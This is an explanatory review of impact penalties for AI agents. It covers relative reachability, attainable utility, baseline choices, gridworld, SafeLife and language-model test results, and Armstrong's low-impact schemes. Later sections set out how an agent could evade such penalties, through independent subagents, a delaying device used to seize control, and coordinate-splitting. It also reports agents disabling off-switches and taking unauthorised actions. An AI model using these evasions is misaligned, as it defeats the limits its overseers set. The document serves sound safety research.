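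Armstrong still thinks it is strictly easier to say what matters for impact than to specify everything people value. People with very different politics would agree that a robot shouldn't smash vases and needn't worry about air currents. Naiff and Goel remark that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact, though not on whether it was good. If people disagree about impact, designers can be cautious and use the highest estimate anyone gives. The measure has to be accurate only for fairly small impacts, because for larger ones it just has to steer the agent back towards smaller ones. It can also use proxies, such as whether the moon is still there. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but an agent that made it disappear would have changed things they do care about.

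These points make a good case that designers need less than a full account of human values, though how much less depends on the task. An agent that cures cancer should allow hospitals to lose income and the population to grow, which are acceptable results of a cure. An agent that paints cars pink should allow the owners to notice, but shouldn't use paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves. The size of a consequence doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. Armstrong argued in 2021 that even making a cup of tea would require a superintelligent AI to weigh so many effects that it might as well learn human values completely. Others replied that the AI could learn what people widely regard as uncontroversial, and stop and ask about everything else.

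Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact once a model understands the world fairly well. They warn that the model might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Even an imperfect measure could help people decide what to check. In one sceptic's example, however, ten checkers can each do four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day, or 440 in all. If the measure ranks a catastrophic action as the thousandth most worrying item, nobody will look at it that day.

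## How do impact penalties work in reinforcement learning, and what have tests shown?

In reinforcement learning, an impact penalty lowers an agent's reward when its actions change what it could reach or achieve afterwards. In small simulated worlds, these penalties have stopped agents from breaking vases and pushing boxes into corners. But some versions made agents behave worse than they did with no penalty, and most of the evidence comes from worlds far simpler than the ones AI agents now work in.

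A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in a state, which describes its whole world at that moment. It takes an action, receives a number called a reward and moves to a new state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward expected if the agent takes action a in state s and does as well as it can from then on.

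Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward r at every step:

r − λ · d(s; b).

Here s is the state the agent has reached, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and λ is the weight. With a suitable weight, an agent making an omelette will break eggs but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

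### What the agent can still reach

One simple measure of deviation is based on how easily the agent could get back from the current state s to the baseline state b. Let reach(x, y) be the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps from state x to y. If γ is 1, this is the agent's best chance of ever getting from x to y. The deviation is 1 − reach(s, b).

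This measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything it can't undo, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. An agent whose task requires one irreversible step therefore has no reason to avoid others.

Relative reachability fixes this by looking at every state instead of only the baseline. It is the average loss of reachability over all the states x in the set S:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

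Suppose a state records only which of 100 vases are broken, and the agent can break vases but can't mend them. With γ equal to 1, breaking one vase makes half of all the states unreachable, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking all 100 raises it to just under 1. The deviation now grows with each broken vase, but the first adds slightly more than the other 99 together. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning from people which ones they value. That could correct the imbalance, but it would put some human values back into the measure.

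### What the agent can still achieve

Alex Turner and two co-authors replaced states with goals. In attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it keeps track of how well it could achieve them. A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), writes the penalised reward as

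r(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing, n is the number of auxiliary goals and Qᵢ is the Q-value for the i-th goal.

If a single auxiliary goal is worth 5 when the agent does nothing and 2 when it acts, the penalty for acting is |2 − 5| = 3. If the action earns a reward of 1 and the penalty's weight is 0.5, the action scores 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Doing nothing scores 0 if it earns no reward, so the agent does nothing.

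The 2019 version divides the penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals after inaction, which is 5 here. The same action then scores 1 − 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.7, and the agent takes it. The formula includes this division because the units of the auxiliary goals are arbitrary, and without it, doubling all their values would double the penalty. As a result, a weight of 0.5 can produce a large penalty in one formula and a small one in the other.

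The penalty would also be 3 if the action raised the value of the auxiliary goal from 5 to 8. Turner and his co-authors count increases because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting increases also limits the agent's ability to make changes people want.

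The auxiliary goals can be random. The designers don't know exactly which goal they should have given the agent, but an action that makes many unrelated goals harder to achieve will probably make that one harder too. Breaking factory equipment, for instance, hinders any goal that involves making things with it. Relative reachability is close to a special case with one auxiliary goal for each state, namely to reach it, where only losses in the ability to achieve these goals are penalised.

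### Choosing the baseline

Both measures need a baseline, and each of the usual choices can lead the agent astray.

| Baseline | What the agent compares its state with | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the beginning | It prevents changes that others make | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| Inaction from the start | The world if it had never acted | It undoes its own good results | It rescues a vase from the belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back |
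| Inaction at each step | The world if it had skipped only its latest action | It misses delayed effects | It drops a vase from a tall building, and the vase breaks several steps later |

Putting the vase back is an example of the offsetting problem. The agent receives the reward once, but it is penalised at every step while the vase stays intact, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

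The stepwise baseline avoids this by penalising each action only once, when it earns its reward. But this misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a roof, the vase is still whole just after the agent lets go, and by the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates doing nothing for a while, both with and without first taking the action, and compares the results.

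Doing nothing may be a poor standard for measuring an agent's impact. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing for a few seconds means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define for every task.

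### The default changes as the agent acts

Rollouts can also miss another kind of side effect, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, an agent has to leave a house and go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent is penalised, whether or not it means to close the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing, so walking away adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to close the door.

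Restarting the baseline can also make an agent inconsistent over time. Suppose the agent compares each whole plan with doing nothing from that moment on, a broken vase counts as an impact of 5, and the effort of closing the door adds a penalty of 1. In the house, the agent plans to close the door after leaving, for a penalty of 1 instead of 5. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so leaving the door open carries no penalty. Closing the door carries a penalty of 1, or 6 if the measure also counts changes for the better, so the agent drops its plan. If it could foresee this while still in the house, it might fit a spring to the door so that the door would close anyway.

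Adding up the stepwise penalties in advance stops an agent from changing its plan like this, but the agent still leaves the door open. With the baseline of inaction from the start, an intact vase remains the point of comparison throughout, so the agent closes the door. But that baseline also leads it to put rescued vases back on conveyor belts.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) derive the penalty from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent gets a bonus for being able to complete an unknown future task, so breaking a vase reduces its bonus by ruling out tasks that need the vase.

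Each possible task is to reach some state, and all are equally likely. If task i has probability F(i) and would take Nᵢ(s) steps from state s, the bonus is

β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

Here β is the weight on future tasks, and D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise.

An agent with this bonus will still take the sushi, because future tasks involving the sushi become impossible if a customer eats it. Consider a world with two states, where doing nothing leads irreversibly from the first to the second. An agent with γ = 0.99 has a reason to stay in the first state unless tasks in the second are at least 100 times as likely as tasks in the first.

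The remedy is to count only tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing. The agent imagines a second agent that has done nothing since the start and is now in state b, and replaces Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(b). With γ equal to 0.9, a task that would take two steps from s and four from b counts as 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so being two steps closer brings no advantage. A task that is impossible from b adds nothing to the bonus, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to interfere with the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, an agent with no current task maximises this bonus by doing nothing. In such environments, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

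The proof doesn't cover chance events. Suppose a person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person when they would knock it over, or break the vase itself when they wouldn't. Comparing averages won't ensure this, because an agent that always saved the vase from the person but broke it itself 10% of the time would leave the average unchanged. The agent would need to know what would have happened on that occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events, but it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

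This baseline also brings back the incentive to undo good results. Krakovna and colleagues propose handling this through the task reward. If the agent earns a reward for every state in which the vase is intact, rather than for taking it off the belt, it loses reward by putting the vase back. An agent sent to the store can still close the door, because the task doesn't require the door to stay open. Designers must then specify everything the task should achieve, but not everything the agent should leave alone.

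### Tests on small grids

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In the 2018 tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents trained for 10,000 episodes (complete attempts at a task), and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour.

In two test worlds, a badly chosen penalty was worse than none. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. In the conveyor-belt vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while one with a discounted relative reachability penalty and the inaction-from-the-start baseline scored 0. In a third world, the shortest path to the goal pushed a box into a corner where nobody could retrieve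 it. The agent scored 0 there both without a penalty and with a penalty based only on getting back to the baseline, but close to 1 with relative reachability or attainable utility.

With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three worlds. Relative reachability without discounting also did well in all three when the baseline was inaction from the start. This version doesn't penalise reversible changes, so the agent incurred no penalty for rescuing the vase and had no reason to undo the rescue.

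These scores make the penalties look more effective than they are, because the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure hidden from the agent. Designers who had such a measure could reward the agent with it directly. The tests show that a suitable weight existed, but they don't show that designers could have found it without that measure.

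In 2019, Turner and his co-authors tested attainable utility preservation in five simulated worlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals. Each world gave the agent a chance to do one unwanted thing: jam a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt or block a moving pallet. An ordinary learning agent failed the first three tests. An agent using attainable utility preservation passed all five when it had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead.

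The researchers then changed one design choice at a time. With the starting-state baseline, the agent disabled the off-switch and blocked the pallet. With the inaction-from-the-start baseline, it put the vase back. When the penalty counted only losses, it disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability in its original form failed the off-switch and vase tests, but Turner and his co-authors expected it to pass all five if it used their baseline and also counted increases. The results are therefore better evidence for their baseline and for counting increases than for using goals instead of states.

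A version that learned without a model failed only the off-switch test, because Q-values made the penalty for disabling the switch too small. The agent had two steps in which to disable it. A Q-value is calculated as if the agent will act optimally after the current step, so for an auxiliary goal of staying on, the value of doing nothing at the first step included disabling the switch at the second. Disabling it immediately therefore appeared to gain only one more step, which gave a penalty of 1. If the comparison had been with actually being switched off, the difference would have been 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor used in the test.

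In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect. This supports the idea that many goals depend on the same things, although goals would almost inevitably overlap in this way in a world with only a few dozen states.

The 2020 tests compared an exact calculation of the future-task bonus with a neural network's estimate of it. In the two hardest worlds, the agent had to collect coins without trapping boxes against the walls. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode or, in the sushi world, interferences with the sushi.

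| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, estimated | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

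With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and the estimate failed to prevent about a third of the side effects. For agents using the exact calculation, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight at which the agent still earned the full task reward. For agents using the estimate, they allowed the reward to fall to 90%. Designers could follow this rule without knowing which side effects to look for, so these results are more convincing than the 2018 results.

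### SafeLife

The test suite *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) is harder than the gridworlds in Turner's earlier tests because it has billions of states rather than dozens. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. Its designers thought that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

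Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli worked on this problem the next year. Their agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but its reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. They measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent.

Random goals over so many states would have been too hard to learn, so the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. This number, which nobody had chosen to represent anything, was the only auxiliary reward. The agent learned Q-values for it over a million steps, then trained with the penalty for 3.9 million steps as the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

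The comparison is with an agent that PPO, a standard training method, trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

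For most tasks, the researchers generated four sets of eight worlds and trained five agents on each. They also tried a cruder penalty based on how many cells had changed since the start. On the second and third tasks, this penalty prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation, but the agent earned less reward. On the last task, where cells changed by themselves, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

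The rise in reward surprised the researchers, who guessed that the penalty might have helped the agent learn. They also couldn't explain why one auxiliary goal worked well while four or eight worked worse, even though adding goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. In a separate set of runs on the first task, side effects fell only to just over half. The size of the benefit seems to have depended a lot on which worlds the generator produced.

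They tested the agents in the worlds they had trained them in. When every episode took place in a new world, side effects rose but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty. At a penalty weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving, which is the idleness that Armstrong and Levinstein expected from too large a penalty.

### Do the measures work outside simple worlds?

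*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), another project that used SafeLife, described earlier work on side effects as mostly limited to simple gridworlds. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, made much the same judgement about impact measures in general. They require someone to observe the state of the world, and an advanced agent may work in settings that nobody can observe completely. Osogami was arguing for a rival approach, which limits how many actions an agent may take in a row without supervision, but the objection is serious. An agent that sends emails and edits files changes what is on other people's computers and what those people think, and neither the agent nor its designers can list all of these changes.

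Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, addresses this problem by measuring changes in what the agent believes. Let b be its beliefs about the state before it acts, b′ its beliefs afterwards, and u₁ to uₖ a set of auxiliary utilities between 0 and 1. The penalty is

(1/k) · Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|,

where E_b and E_b′ are averages according to those beliefs. If an agent is 90% sure that a tap works before it digs and 60% sure afterwards, an auxiliary utility of 1 for a working tap changes by 0.3.

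The definition treats inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is. This causes no problems in a single-round game. In a changing world, it would act like a starting-state baseline that resets at every step, so an agent might again have a reason to prevent changes that other people make.

Low impact ranks fourth among the agent's five utilities, above only its ordinary task. The gap between the last two must satisfy

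α₄ > (2B/|c|) · α₅,

where α₄ and α₅ are the weights on low impact and on the task, B limits the size of the task utility, and c appears to be the mildest penalty that the ranking has to enforce. If B is 1 and c is −0.01, low impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task. An agent with this ranking couldn't break eggs for an omelette if any auxiliary utility registered the eggs. The designers would have to choose utilities that ignored the effects they wanted, so they would need to know a good deal about what matters in advance.

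Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation stays bounded when the agent has learned these utilities imperfectly, but the paper's main text contains no experiments. He says that estimates of attainable utility from a model's internal representations work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, or a few thousand words. Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data. Researchers are still studying robot control and code generation, where there are too many possible actions to list.

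Overman and Bayati (2026) ran experiments with language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They kept the form of attainable utility preservation but replaced the Q-values with scores from several smaller language models acting as judges. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action.

Their method also adjusts the weight automatically. Designers choose an acceptable rate of violations, and the weight rises after each violation and falls after each clean step. With a target of 10% and the step size they used, a violation adds 0.09 and a clean step subtracts 0.01, so the weight holds steady when about one step in ten has a violation.

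One test used text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned 54.0 points. With a target violation rate of 15%, the actual rate was 12.7% and the agent earned 55.5 points. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the agent earned 39.5 points, not much more than the 35.0 it earned by always taking the safest option. In a coding test, the judges also kept a stronger model's rate of harmful changes near the target, but the model solved fewer problems.

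This method is a practical way to choose a weight, but only for harms that people can tolerate. Overman and Bayati accept that it doesn't suit very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate. It also no longer measures impact in the original sense. The judges score how far an action respects honesty, fairness and other principles, and the baseline in the games is the option with the fewest violations, so both the scores and the baseline already depend on human values.

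Osogami's judgement of the measures themselves therefore still seems right. Tests in SafeLife used attainable utility with far more than a few dozen states, but only in a simulated grid. Nayebi's version has proofs but hasn't been tested in open-ended settings. Overman and Bayati got the formula to work with language models by changing what it measures.

Other researchers study side effects in language-model agents without calculating a general impact measure. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces some of this work to relative reachability and to earlier ways of learning which actions are reversible. One system it describes, POLAR, stops an agent from using a tool when the result would be hard to reverse. Researchers have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating these agents, not when training them.

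*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an evaluation of this kind, with 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each of 11 models attempted every task, and a program checked whether the model had reached the goal and whether it had changed anything without permission. The models took unauthorised actions in 15.2% of all runs. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, which a test of success alone would have missed. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the rest.

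An impact penalty might not prevent many of these mistakes. If a user asks an agent to write to Alex and the address book lists two people called Alex, emailing the wrong one changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals about as little as emailing the right one. The agent needs to notice the ambiguity and ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, the researchers gave their trained models tasks with ambiguous contacts that hadn't appeared in training, and none of the models had learned to ask.

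## Can an agent with low measured impact still have a large effect?

It can, because an impact penalty applies only to the worlds and abilities its designers chose to measure. Armstrong first used this limitation deliberately to get a large benefit from agents with almost no measured impact. He then noticed that it also allows large unwanted effects if an agent builds another agent.

### Two coordinates for one laser

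A single agent with a strong impact penalty wouldn't deflect an asteroid, since saving the planet changes almost everything about the future. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore have two agents aim a laser at the asteroid, with Alice supplying the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. They restrict each agent's utility to worlds in which the other is off. In another version, which works the same way, each agent assumes that noise has scrambled the other's signal.

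| Alice | Bob | Laser | Whose objective covers this world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Hits | Neither |
| On | Off | Misses | Alice's |
| Off | On | Misses | Bob's |
| Off | Off | Misses | Both |

Alice's penalty compares the world where she is on and Bob is off with the world where both are off. The laser misses in both worlds, so she can supply her true coordinate at almost no penalty. Bob can do the same. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being off, the probability that both are on is about 0.999998. In that world the laser destroys the asteroid, an effect that neither penalty includes.

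Armstrong liked this design because "deflect the asteroid but otherwise change little" is hard to define. He thought low impact was easier to define, and that making an agent act on a false assumption was easier still. The penalty should also stop Alice from escaping or hiding something dangerous in her coordinate, as long as doing so would make a difference if Bob were off.

One commenter objected that Alice must allow some chance that people will get the y-coordinate another way. Suppose each coordinate has 1,000 possible settings, and a random device fills in any that is missing. With Bob off, Alice's true coordinate raises the chance of a hit from one in a million to one in a thousand. If her impact measure counts expected lives, that increase amounts to about 8 million lives, and she may refuse to help. To prevent this, the designers would have to make a miss almost certain when Bob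 is off.

Another commenter pointed out that Alice might start something whose consequences the asteroid would wipe out. She could run a Ponzi scheme to pay for more computers, recruiting only people who wouldn't want their money back before the asteroid arrived. In her included worlds, the collision comes before the scheme collapses. In the actual world, the laser works, the scheme collapses, and the investors lose their savings. The design gives Alice no reason to care about anything that happens after the collision date.

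The arrangement also fails if the agents can meet. If Alice and Bob are robots that have to walk to the laser, each will act as if the other were off, even while seeing it at work. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots to come up with complicated explanations for this, and say they probably wouldn't behave like low-impact laser aimers.

### Exempting the result people want

Designers can also permit a large effect by leaving it out of the penalty. Let X be the event that the agent is on, O the message it sends and V a list of measurements of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing only worlds that contain the same message:

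R = max over V of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|.

A backup system sends a random message if the agent is off, so every message is possible whether the agent is on or off. The impact penalty discourages the agent from influencing the world in other ways, but it doesn't limit the message's effect on its readers.

A more careful version exempts only a successful outcome. Suppose the agent recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random device recommends one if the agent is off. Let A be a later announcement that the recommended stock did better than all the others. Without the agent, A has a probability of 1/1,000. The world where the agent is on and A happens has to resemble the world where the random device got lucky. The agent can still make A far more likely, so its owners get rich much as they would have from a lucky guess. Armstrong and Levinstein call the agent a "probability pump". They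 warn against making A the agent's goal, because people could make the announcement without having got rich.

Low-impact agents might also produce a large combined effect that nobody planned. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each agent indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, which they call a patch rather than a general solution. Indifference removes an agent's reason to coordinate with the others, but mutually indifferent agents can still have an enormous effect together, as in the laser example. If a thousand agents each draw a little water from one reservoir, and each agent's penalty is measured only in worlds where the others are off, no agent is penalised for the resulting drought.

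### A robot that checks on Bob

Armstrong conceded that this design is flawed because Alice could leave the job to a subagent, such as a robot that supplies the coordinate if Bob is off and does something disastrous if he is on.

Armstrong thought the robot would probably be safe if it behaved the same way whether Bob was on or off. Alice needs the robot to have low impact when Bob is off, and she can't foresee every situation it will meet, so she has a reason to make it harmless in general. The designers then have to stop the robot's behaviour from depending on Bob.

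Armstrong proposed a test in which an imaginary superintelligence examines Alice's output. It knows that she cares only about worlds in which some event does not happen, but it doesn't know which event. If it could work out from the robot's program that the event concerned Bob, Alice would lose utility. Her objective would have three parts: her task, low impact if Bob is off, and a robot whose program gives no clue that Bob matters. The test would also have to detect indirect clues, such as an instruction to react to a second set of footprints. Armstrong said the idea still had problems to fix.

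### When the president doesn't die

Armstrong stated the problem more generally in *The president didn't die*. He considered an AI that behaves well if a certain event happens, and asked how its designers could make it behave well if the event doesn't happen, even though they can't define good behaviour. His example is the death of the US president on 1 April. Everyone would hear about the death, so the designers can't rely on an unobserved accident in a noisy wire.

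Good behaviour in the worlds an agent's objective covers may not carry over to other worlds by itself. For example, an AI might launch a coup to stop a vice president who would start a nuclear war on taking office. It could follow the rule "launch a coup if the vice president becomes president" or the rule "launch a coup on 2 April". Both rules lead to the same action if the president dies. If the president lives, the AI does no harm under the first rule but overthrows a peaceful government under the second.

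Forbidding the AI to take the death into account doesn't help, because it could react to news reports of the death instead. If it is made to believe in the death regardless of the evidence, it imagines conspiracies, as in Armstrong's Kennedy example. The researcher Daniel Dewey imagined an AI that forms accurate beliefs but changes this one fact before each prediction. If the death would have made nuclear war inevitable, this AI walks through an intact Paris acting as if it were in a crater, and starts digging for the remains when it comes to an army barracks.

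Designers might instead let the AI consider things that depend on the president's death, such as war and peace, but not the death itself. If this rule applies to the AI's decisions, the AI can decide to build a second AI that finds out whether the president died and acts accordingly, as with Alice's robot. If the rule applies to its utility function, the AI can define a variable that means "war if the president died and peace if the president lived". A utility function based on this variable contains no direct reference to the death, but it could assign higher utility to peace in one case and to war in the other.

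### Natural categories

Such a variable seems artificial, so Armstrong looked for a way to exclude unnatural categories. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous with the word "grue", which roughly means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. "Bleen" means the reverse. In *Green emeralds, grue diamonds*, Armstrong imagines a planet where diamonds glow green under some of its suns and blue under another. People there find grue as ordinary as green but think bleen absurd, while bleen is ordinary on a planet with different suns. A category can therefore be natural in one universe and artificial in another.

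Armstrong's solution, in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, relies on the evidence that the AI expects to find. Let X be the event that Bob is on, Z a variable that Alice might use in the robot's goal, and E the evidence. She should choose variables for which this number is small:

Var(log [P(X and Z | E) · P(¬X and ¬Z | E) / (P(X and ¬Z | E) · P(¬X and Z | E))]).

The fraction inside the logarithm measures how strongly X and Z are linked, and equals 1 if they are independent. The variance measures how much the link changes with the evidence.

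Suppose the chance of war doesn't depend on Bob, whatever the evidence. If Z means "war", the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm is always 0 and the variance is 0. If Z instead means "either there is war or Bob is on, but not both", the fraction is the square of the odds against war. If the evidence is equally likely to put the chance of war at 1% or at 99%, the logarithm is about 9.2 or −9.2, and the variance is about 84. Alice should therefore build the robot's goal from "war" rather than from the artificial variable.

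Armstrong added a limit on how much each variable can depend on Bob. No value of a variable may be more than 100 times as likely, or less than a hundredth as likely, when Bob is on as when he is off. Alice's robot would almost never meet Bob's robot if Bob were off, so such a meeting exceeds the limit and can't appear in the robot's goal. Armstrong assumed that a well-aimed laser makes a collision about a tenth as likely, which is within the limit. He hoped that each robot would then ignore the other, aim correctly and otherwise have low impact.

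He wrote that the general problem had proved "much harder than expected", and he wasn't sure his solution was sound. If Alice can't build a robot that meets the conditions, she does nothing, which is safe but useless. If some variable depends on Bob in a way the conditions don't exclude, the robot's behaviour in the actual world is undefined.

A commenter suggested that the robot's goal could be to create another agent with a certain fixed source code. Whether the robot has done this doesn't depend on Bob, but the new agent might start a nuclear war if Bob is on. Armstrong replied that his conditions would exclude this goal, because a later war would be evidence that the robot had created the agent if Bob was on, but not if Bob was off. The commenter answered that the same argument would exclude the goal "supply the correct coordinate", since a destroyed asteroid is evidence of a correct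 coordinate only if both agents are on.

Armstrong agreed that this observation couldn't be a natural category, and said Alice would have to use "the asteroid hits the Earth" instead. But preventing a large effect then depended mostly on the limit of 100, which would let a robot raise the chance of nuclear war from one in a thousand to one in ten. The discussion turned to lowering the limit to 2 and making an exception for the asteroid, and ended with an admission that this might be the "fatal flaw". Armstrong and Levinstein likewise say there is no easy way to separate natural categories from unnatural ones.

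### An agent whose own abilities don't change

Subagents also weaken penalties based on attainable utility, even when the penalty covers every possible world. These penalties depend on how well the agent itself could achieve auxiliary goals, so they may miss what a separate subagent can do. Armstrong illustrates this with a robot on a grid in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

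The agent earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is for any robot to reach a red button, which is eight moves from the start. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red button, while a long corridor stays at least eight moves from the red button. The agent can also assemble a second robot from nearby parts.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent could get 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, by walking from its starting position to the red button. If it had done nothing from the start, this value would have stayed the same, so 0.43 is the baseline for each situation in the table.

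| Situation | Attainable reward from the red button | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is one move from the red button | 0.90 | +0.47 |
| Agent is at the start, independent subagent is one move from the button | 0.43 | 0 |
| Agent is at the start, obedient subagent is one move from the button | 0.90 | +0.47 |
| Agent has given its legs to an independent subagent that avoids the button | 0 | −0.43 |

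If the penalty counts increases, the agent has to take the long corridor. An independent subagent can take the short one, because the calculation assumes that the agent will start pursuing the red button but not that the subagent will. Armstrong compares the subagent to a boulder rolling past the button. Momentum fixes the boulder's path and a program fixes the subagent's path, so it is unclear what it would mean to ask where either could have gone instead.

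The subagent still has to avoid pressing the red button. If it were about to step on the button, the agent could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting, and the penalty would rise. But the subagent is allowed to become able to press the button, which the agent itself has to avoid.

A penalty on losses is harder to evade. If the agent gives away its legs, it can no longer reach the red button unless the subagent obeys its orders, so it can't cripple itself to build an independent helper. If the penalty counts both gains and losses, then to avoid it the agent needs a subagent that would obey an order to press the button but take eight moves to get there. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps little cash in their pocket but carries a bank card, so they can always withdraw more.

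He concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it still mostly works. Attainable utility preservation also counts gains, to limit the agent's power, and a subagent mostly defeats that purpose. Naiff and Goel note that a measure based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of measurements, doesn't have this weakness, because it counts a change regardless of which agent caused it.

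### Doing nothing from then on

The stepwise baseline, which did well in the early gridworld tests, gives the subagent even more freedom. With this baseline, the penalty is always zero when the agent does nothing, which the agent can exploit as follows:

1. It assembles the second robot without changing how quickly it could itself reach the red button.
2. It programs the robot to stand still for two turns and then do as it likes.
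3. It switches the robot on. The agent could still walk straight to the red button, so its attainable reward hasn't changed.
4. It does nothing for the rest of the episode and incurs no penalty, while the robot acts without limits.

Inaction rollouts, which compare what would happen if the agent did nothing for a while, prevent part of this trick. The agent really is doing nothing, so the subagent can't behave well in the imagined future and badly in the real one. But Armstrong argues that the penalty then works like the inaction-from-the-start baseline, except that it starts when the agent creates the subagent, so the subagent can still gain power.

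Armstrong argues that an agent can reduce the penalty by restricting its own future actions, so it might not need a subagent. For example, if it could stop itself from turning while it walked, it could go past the red button without becoming able to step on it. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong attributes such inconsistent behaviour to calculating what the agent could achieve with its best policy, rather than to resetting the baseline, so changing the baseline alone wouldn't solve the problem.

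### The delaying device

A commenter found a related trick in 2018, when Turner first proposed attainable utility preservation. Suppose an agent can seize control of the world in 100 steps, and doing so is also the best way to start pursuing every auxiliary goal. Each step towards control would normally incur a penalty, because it brings the agent one step closer to all those goals than doing nothing would.

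The agent therefore builds a device that monitors it for the next 100 steps. If the agent never pauses, the device delays it by one step at the end. If the agent pauses once, that pause already delays it by one step, so the device does nothing. Either way, the agent seizes control after 101 steps. Every step of the plan now leaves the auxiliary goals exactly as attainable as pausing would, so the penalty for each step is zero.

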